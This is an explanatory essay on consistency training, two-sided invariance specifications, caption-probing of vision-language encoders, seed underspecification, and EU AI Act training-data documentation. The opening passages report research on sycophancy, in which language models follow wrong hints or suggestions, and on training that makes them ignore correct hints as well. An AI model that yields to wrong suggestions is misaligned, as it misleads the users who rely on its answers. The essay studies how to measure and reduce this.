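Varying the position of the hint in training is easier, and it worked as intended. When Gupta and colleagues placed hints at all four positions, BCT's reduction in following wrong hints at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma. On Llama, a 21% increase became a 55% reduction, but the reduction at the start of the prompt fell from 72% to 38%. The models also responded even less to correct hints, so broader training without better targets just makes the model ignore hints in more places.

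Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address a different weakness, which is that BCT trains on a fixed set of answers. In their method, the model in training writes its own answer y to the prompt with the hint. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives the clean prompt, then scores each word. Training reduces the gap

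log p_θ(y_t | earlier words, prompt with hint) − log p₀(y_t | earlier words, clean prompt),

so the model gets feedback on what it currently writes.

The new method lowered the average rate at which three models chose a wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed answers. It also did less damage to other abilities. Training on fixed answers to reduce sycophancy made gpt-oss-20b lose 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while with the new method it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores.

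However, Han and colleagues report results only for wrong suggestions, and their objective, like BCT's, is best satisfied by a model that answers as if the hint weren't there. Better training could therefore make the model ignore correct hints more reliably too.

Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, may be more promising. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting good advice, while preference training could teach it when to accept. They also cite a benchmark by Yang and Yeung on which preference training succeeded at this but ordinary fine-tuning on the same targets did not. If that result holds more widely, it would help explain why the Bayesian targets achieved so little, because BCT trains models on them with ordinary fine-tuning.

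## Recording, specifying and verifying what a model may ignore

The original tests of consistency training covered wrong hints, which the models should ignore, but not correct hints, which they should respond to. Adding more wrong hints wouldn't have revealed that the models also ignored correct ones, and neither would a mathematical proof that covered every possible wrong hint.

### A model that passes every stability proof

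Suppose a hospital wants a guarantee that small changes in brightness won't alter the answers of a model that screens mammograms for cancer. Let K be the set of such label-keeping changes. The requirement is

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every film x and every t in K.

For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove a statement like this for a whole range of inputs without trying them one by one. But a model that answers "no cancer" to every film also meets the requirement, so a verifier could correctly certify it. Adding more changes to K doesn't rule this model out, because its answer stays the same under all of them.

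Also requiring high accuracy rules out many constant models, but not this one, which is 99.5% accurate if 5 films in 1,000 show cancer. An accuracy requirement can also miss a model whose answers vary in general but stay the same across a change that matters. The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed in this way despite its mathematical guarantee.

The missing half is a set C of label-changing edits, each with its new right answer. If y(x) is the right answer for x and y_t(x) the right answer after edit t, the specification becomes

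f(t(x)) = y(x) for every t in K,

f(t(x)) = y_t(x) for every t in C.

No constant model can satisfy both lines, because an edit in C changes the right answer. Using y(x) instead of f(x) in the first line also rules out a model that is stable but wrong.

The task determines which set an edit belongs to. Mirroring belongs in C for a network that distinguishes left breasts from right, and in K for one that distinguishes camera views. A developer can therefore write a fairly complete specification for one use of a model, but not for a general-purpose chatbot whose users decide what to ask.

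The second line is usually harder to prove. "Brighten by up to 10%" is easy to write as a formula and "add a tumour" isn't, so auditors mostly have to check label-changing edits with examples. Mirroring is an exception. Let m(x) be the mirror image of film x, and h(x) the score that any network gives to the film. Define

g(x) = h(x) − h(m(x)),

and answer "left" if g(x) is positive and "right" if it is negative. Mirroring a film twice restores it, so

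g(m(x)) = h(m(x)) − h(x) = −g(x).

The answer therefore switches sides for every film when it is mirrored, whatever the network has learned, except where g(x) is exactly 0 and there is no answer. This proves that the model responds to mirroring, but checking whether it names the correct side still requires labelled films.

Language models rarely come with such guarantees. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) cites a proof by Egressy and Stühmer that a common language-model design can treat reordered items consistently, but only after they replaced the way it encodes position and the rule that lets each word draw only on earlier ones. It also cites experiments by Fatemi and colleagues in which describing the same set of linked items in different ways changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

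### A two-sided test of captions

Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested both halves of such a specification on nine encoders that score how well a caption matches an image. The test used 40,000 photographs, each with five human-written captions. For each caption, a program generated up to six paraphrases, which should leave the score about the same, and up to six "flips", which change one word naming an object, colour or number and should lower the score. For example, "a brown dog" might become "a brown horse".

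If s(I, c) is the cosine similarity between image I and caption c, the three measures are

invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|,

sensitivity gap = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†),

positive rate = share of flips for which s(I, c) > s(I, c†).

Suppose a caption scores 0.30, its paraphrase 0.29 and its flip 0.25. The invariance error is 0.01, the gap is 0.05, and the flip counts as a success. An encoder that gives every caption 0.30 has a perfect invariance error of 0, but its gap and positive rate are also 0, since a tie doesn't count as a success.

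These are the results for six of the nine encoders:

| Encoder | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6 |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9 |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4 |

The large SigLIP would probably pass a one-sided test, since its invariance error is close to those of the CLIP models. But it scored the original caption above the flip only 53.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

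Encoders differ in how widely their scores spread, so the raw errors aren't strictly comparable. Dividing the gap by the invariance error makes the encoders easier to compare. This ratio is 3 for CLIP, meaning that, on average, a flip lowers its score by three times as much as a paraphrase shifts it. The ratio is 6 for EVA02-CLIP and about 0.15 for the large SigLIP.

Lee suggests that SigLIP does badly because its training scores each image and caption as a separate pair, while CLIP's training ranks captions against each other. That explanation is doubtful because SigLIP is good at classifying photographs, which it does by comparing captions that name different objects, and the object flips are almost the same task. Scores this close to guessing could also come from a mistake in the test, such as preparing the text differently from how it was prepared in SigLIP's training. An auditor who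 gets this result should first check that the encoder still classifies ordinary photographs correctly in the same set-up.

The breakdown by type of flip is more useful than the overall rate. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the original caption higher than the flipped one 95.5% of the time when the flip changed an object, 82.7% when it changed a colour and 66.5% when it changed a number. The last figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to search photographs by the number of people in them.

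The result also depends on how hard the edits are. EVA02-CLIP's invariance error was 0.004 with simple paraphrases, which only add a phrase such as "a photo of", and rose to 0.009 with paraphrases that changed the grammar or vocabulary. When the program paraphrased a caption and then flipped a word in it, the positive rate of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 86.6% to 74.7%, while EVA02-CLIP's stayed at about 90%. Testing the two kinds of edit only separately would not have shown this difference.

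This test doesn't require access to a model's internals, and a program writes all the edits. But the program replaces words without using the photograph. Changing "dog" to "cat" doesn't make a caption wrong if the photograph shows both animals, so some apparent failures may be correct answers.

### Fifty models from one recipe

Even a complete record of the training pipeline wouldn't fully determine how the finished model behaves. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples similar to the training data that developers set aside for testing.

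*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with the same pipeline and data. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They scored 75.9% on ordinary photographs, give or take 0.11 points. On corrupted photographs, with changes such as pixelation or motion blur, some scores varied by orders of magnitude more.

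The group found the same pattern in every field they tried. The seed affected how well networks for detecting eye disease handled pictures from a new type of camera, and how well networks for detecting skin conditions did on different skin types. It also affected how much language models relied on links between gender and occupation. These models are now old, but the pattern also appeared in a much larger image model whose training runs differed only in the seed for fine-tuning.

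An auditor who read only the recipe would have to give all fifty networks the same verdict. Suppose a use requires 60% accuracy on blurred photographs and 35 of the fifty networks reach it. The auditor could then say only that the released network has a 70% chance of being accurate enough. To find out whether it is, the auditor has to test that network, and test it again if the developer retrains it with a new seed.

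Some invariances are the same for every seed, such as those created when preprocessing merges inputs. Changing the random start hardly changed the internal invariance that Quiroga and colleagues measured, but it changed how networks that Lyle and colleagues trained on digits handled images of rotated clothing. A training recipe is therefore probably a better guide to a model's behaviour on familiar data than on unfamiliar data.

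A developer can also use the variation by training several networks and releasing the one that does best on the stress tests. That network's score will be partly luck, so the final check needs new test examples. D'Amour and Heller recommend writing down each requirement beyond ordinary accuracy and testing for it. They expect developers to revise the requirements and the tests as the network's use changes.

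### What developers disclose

Outside auditors often can't read a model's training recipe. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the public documentation of 41 language-model releases against 24 pretraining criteria from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. On average, a release met 8.9 of them. The 27 releases with downloadable weights but little else averaged 5.2, and the 14 that also shared most of their training code and data averaged 16.1. Part of that gap exists because sharing code and data itself meets some of the criteria.

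Of the 27 releases in the first group, 14 gave enough detail about the purpose of their data processing, 10 about its methods and 6 about its techniques. None gave access to the training code. A low score means only that the documents lacked the detail; the developer may still have carried out the step.

Newer releases were often less open than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Totals can also hide losses. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta described its data processing again, but it lost points for the mix of languages and the use of user data. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both met 17 criteria, but OLMo 3 lost three that OLMo 2 had met and gained three others. An auditor therefore can't assume that an old report describes a new model. Islam and Zaman carried information forward only if the later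 documents explicitly said it still applied.

Developers also say little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports to see how developers remove harmful text, and found no mention of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining filter to report. Recent reports that did mention filtering often described it too generally to be useful. Google's report on Gemma, for example, refers to "heuristics and model-based classifiers" that remove harmful or low-quality content, but an auditor would need the word lists, classifiers and thresholds to work out which distinctions the filters might have removed.

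*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to give reasons for every step of collecting and filtering data, and to share the code. With the code, an auditor could run the filter on test sentences and see which ones it discards.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose models must document for regulators, including "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" and the key design choices in training, with the reasons for them. It names filtering but not augmentation or preprocessing, though a regulator could argue that both are key design choices.

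The *Model Documentation Form* is a voluntary part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the law. Providers use the form to give a general description of how they cleaned, normalised and augmented the training data. Its example of augmentation is back-translation, translating text into another language and back to produce a paraphrase. The recommended length for this description is 300 words. The description covers only training data, so a provider could leave out a step that shrinks customers' pictures before the finished model receives them.

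Neither document has to be public. The third does, but it covers the least. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must publish a summary of their training data. The section on data processing covers only how providers respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, and expressly excludes data selection meant to improve the model. Most insults are legal, so a provider could leave an ordinary toxicity filter out of the summary. The notice says the template protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Providers do have to indicate their general approach if they used only part of a large public dataset.

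| Document | Filters | Text normalisation | Augmentation | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Yes | Not named | Not named | Regulators, on request |
| Model Documentation Form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model |
| Public summary | Illegal content, and the general approach to using part of a public dataset | Optional | Optional | Anyone |

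Companies that build on a model may get more information through the Code than from the public summary. Signatories must answer these companies' requests for information needed to understand the model's limitations, normally within 14 days, though trade secrets remain protected. A company that wants to use someone else's image encoder to sort mammograms into left and right could ask whether training included mirror flips. This part of the Code exempts many open-source models, whose users may be able to check the training code themselves.

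*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

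### An illustrative audit record

A useful record would link each step in the pipeline to the difference it may suppress and to a test. Albumentations' *Choosing Augmentations for Model Generalization*, a guide from the makers of a software library for altering images, is a good starting point because it treats every augmentation as a claim that the model's output should stay the same under that change. The claim is false for mirroring if the model has to tell "b" from "d", and for removing colour if it has to judge whether fruit is ripe. The guide suggests showing the altered picture to an expert and dropping the augmentation if the expert hesitates over the label.

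That checks whether the model should ignore a change. The record also needs a test of whether the model does ignore it. The example below uses invented results. Each test has 200 pairs, and the developer decided beforehand that the model must be right about both members of at least 190 pairs.

| Entry | Mirror flip | Text normalisation | Toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | Mirrors half the training films and keeps their labels | Applies NFKC to all text, in training and in use | Discards documents that score above 0.5 on a toxicity classifier |
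| Difference suppressed | Which way the breast points | Superscript or ordinary digits | The same word as an insult or a self-description |
| Use where it matters | Telling left breasts from right | Reading quantities in scientific papers | Screening comments for abuse |
| Pair with different right answers | A film and its mirror image | "10² cells" and "102 cells" | An insult and a self-description that use the same word |
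| Result | Right on both in 58 pairs | Identical after NFKC in all 200 pairs | Right on both in 121 pairs |
| Pair with the same right answer | A film and a slightly darker copy | "café" with the é stored as one character or as two | A self-description and a paraphrase |
| Result | Right on both in 193 pairs | Identical after NFKC in all 200 pairs | Right on both in 192 pairs |
| Decision | Reject for this use; remove the flips, retrain and retest | Reject for this use; change to NFC, retrain and retest | Reject for this use; fine-tune on examples of both meanings and retest |

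All three steps do well on the pairs with the same right answer, so they would have passed an audit that tested only those pairs. The decisions apply only to the uses listed.

The causes of the three failures are not equally certain. The normalisation test needs no model, and its result is conclusive. The mirror-flip result fits the theory, but only retraining without flips would show that they caused the failure. To find out whether the toxicity filter caused the language model's mistakes, the developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered text. The decision about whether to use the model to screen comments doesn't depend on the answer, because a model that confuses insults with self-descriptions is unsuitable whatever the cause.

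### Cost and the changes nobody listed

Testing a model's answers takes fairly few examples. For a developer to have 95% confidence that a model gets at least 95% of a certain kind of pair right, the model has to pass 59 randomly chosen pairs without a mistake. A model that is right exactly 95% of the time would do so with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Requiring 99% accuracy at the same confidence takes 299 pairs. A pipeline with 20 steps and two kinds of pair for each step would need 2,360 pairs at the 95% standard. Testing every combination of two steps would add 190 combinations, so an auditor would have to choose the steps most likely to interact.

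Finding causes takes far more computation. Removing each of the 20 steps in turn means training 20 more models. Since models also differ by seed, a careful comparison might use five seeds for each version, including the original, which comes to 105 training runs. That is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. For augmentations, the Albumentations guide recommends adding one at a time and continuing training from a saved copy of the model, which takes less computation. According to the guide, the result then depends on the order. Continuing from a saved copy is also a poor way to test the removal of a step, because the effects of earlier training can persist, as they did in the ship-recognition networks that had started from ImageNet weights.

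An auditor with a limited budget should therefore start by running the preprocessing on pairs of inputs and comparing the results, then test the model's answers. The auditor should ask for retraining only if the decision depends on why the model ignores a difference.

A budget covers only the differences that someone thought to list. CLIP did well on Lee's test of objects, colours and numbers, but Li and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on captions that reverse left and right. Someone who read only the first result might conclude that CLIP detects wrong captions. The record should name the kinds of change that the auditor considered but didn't test, so that readers don't assume the model passed tests that nobody ran.

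Steps can also have effects that their description doesn't suggest. Albumentations advises developers to rotate all handwritten digits except 6 and 9, which turn into each other. Every clearly sideways digit in the training data then belongs to another class, so the network may learn that a sideways digit is never a 6 or a 9. An audit entry for rotation would probably include an upside-down 6, but might well leave out a sideways one.

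Searches of the finished model can find some unlisted differences, and user complaints will reveal others. The developer should add each one to the specification and test every model that went through the same step. Old records make it possible to find those models. Signatories of the EU's Code must keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after a model's release, but a 300-word general description may not mention the step.
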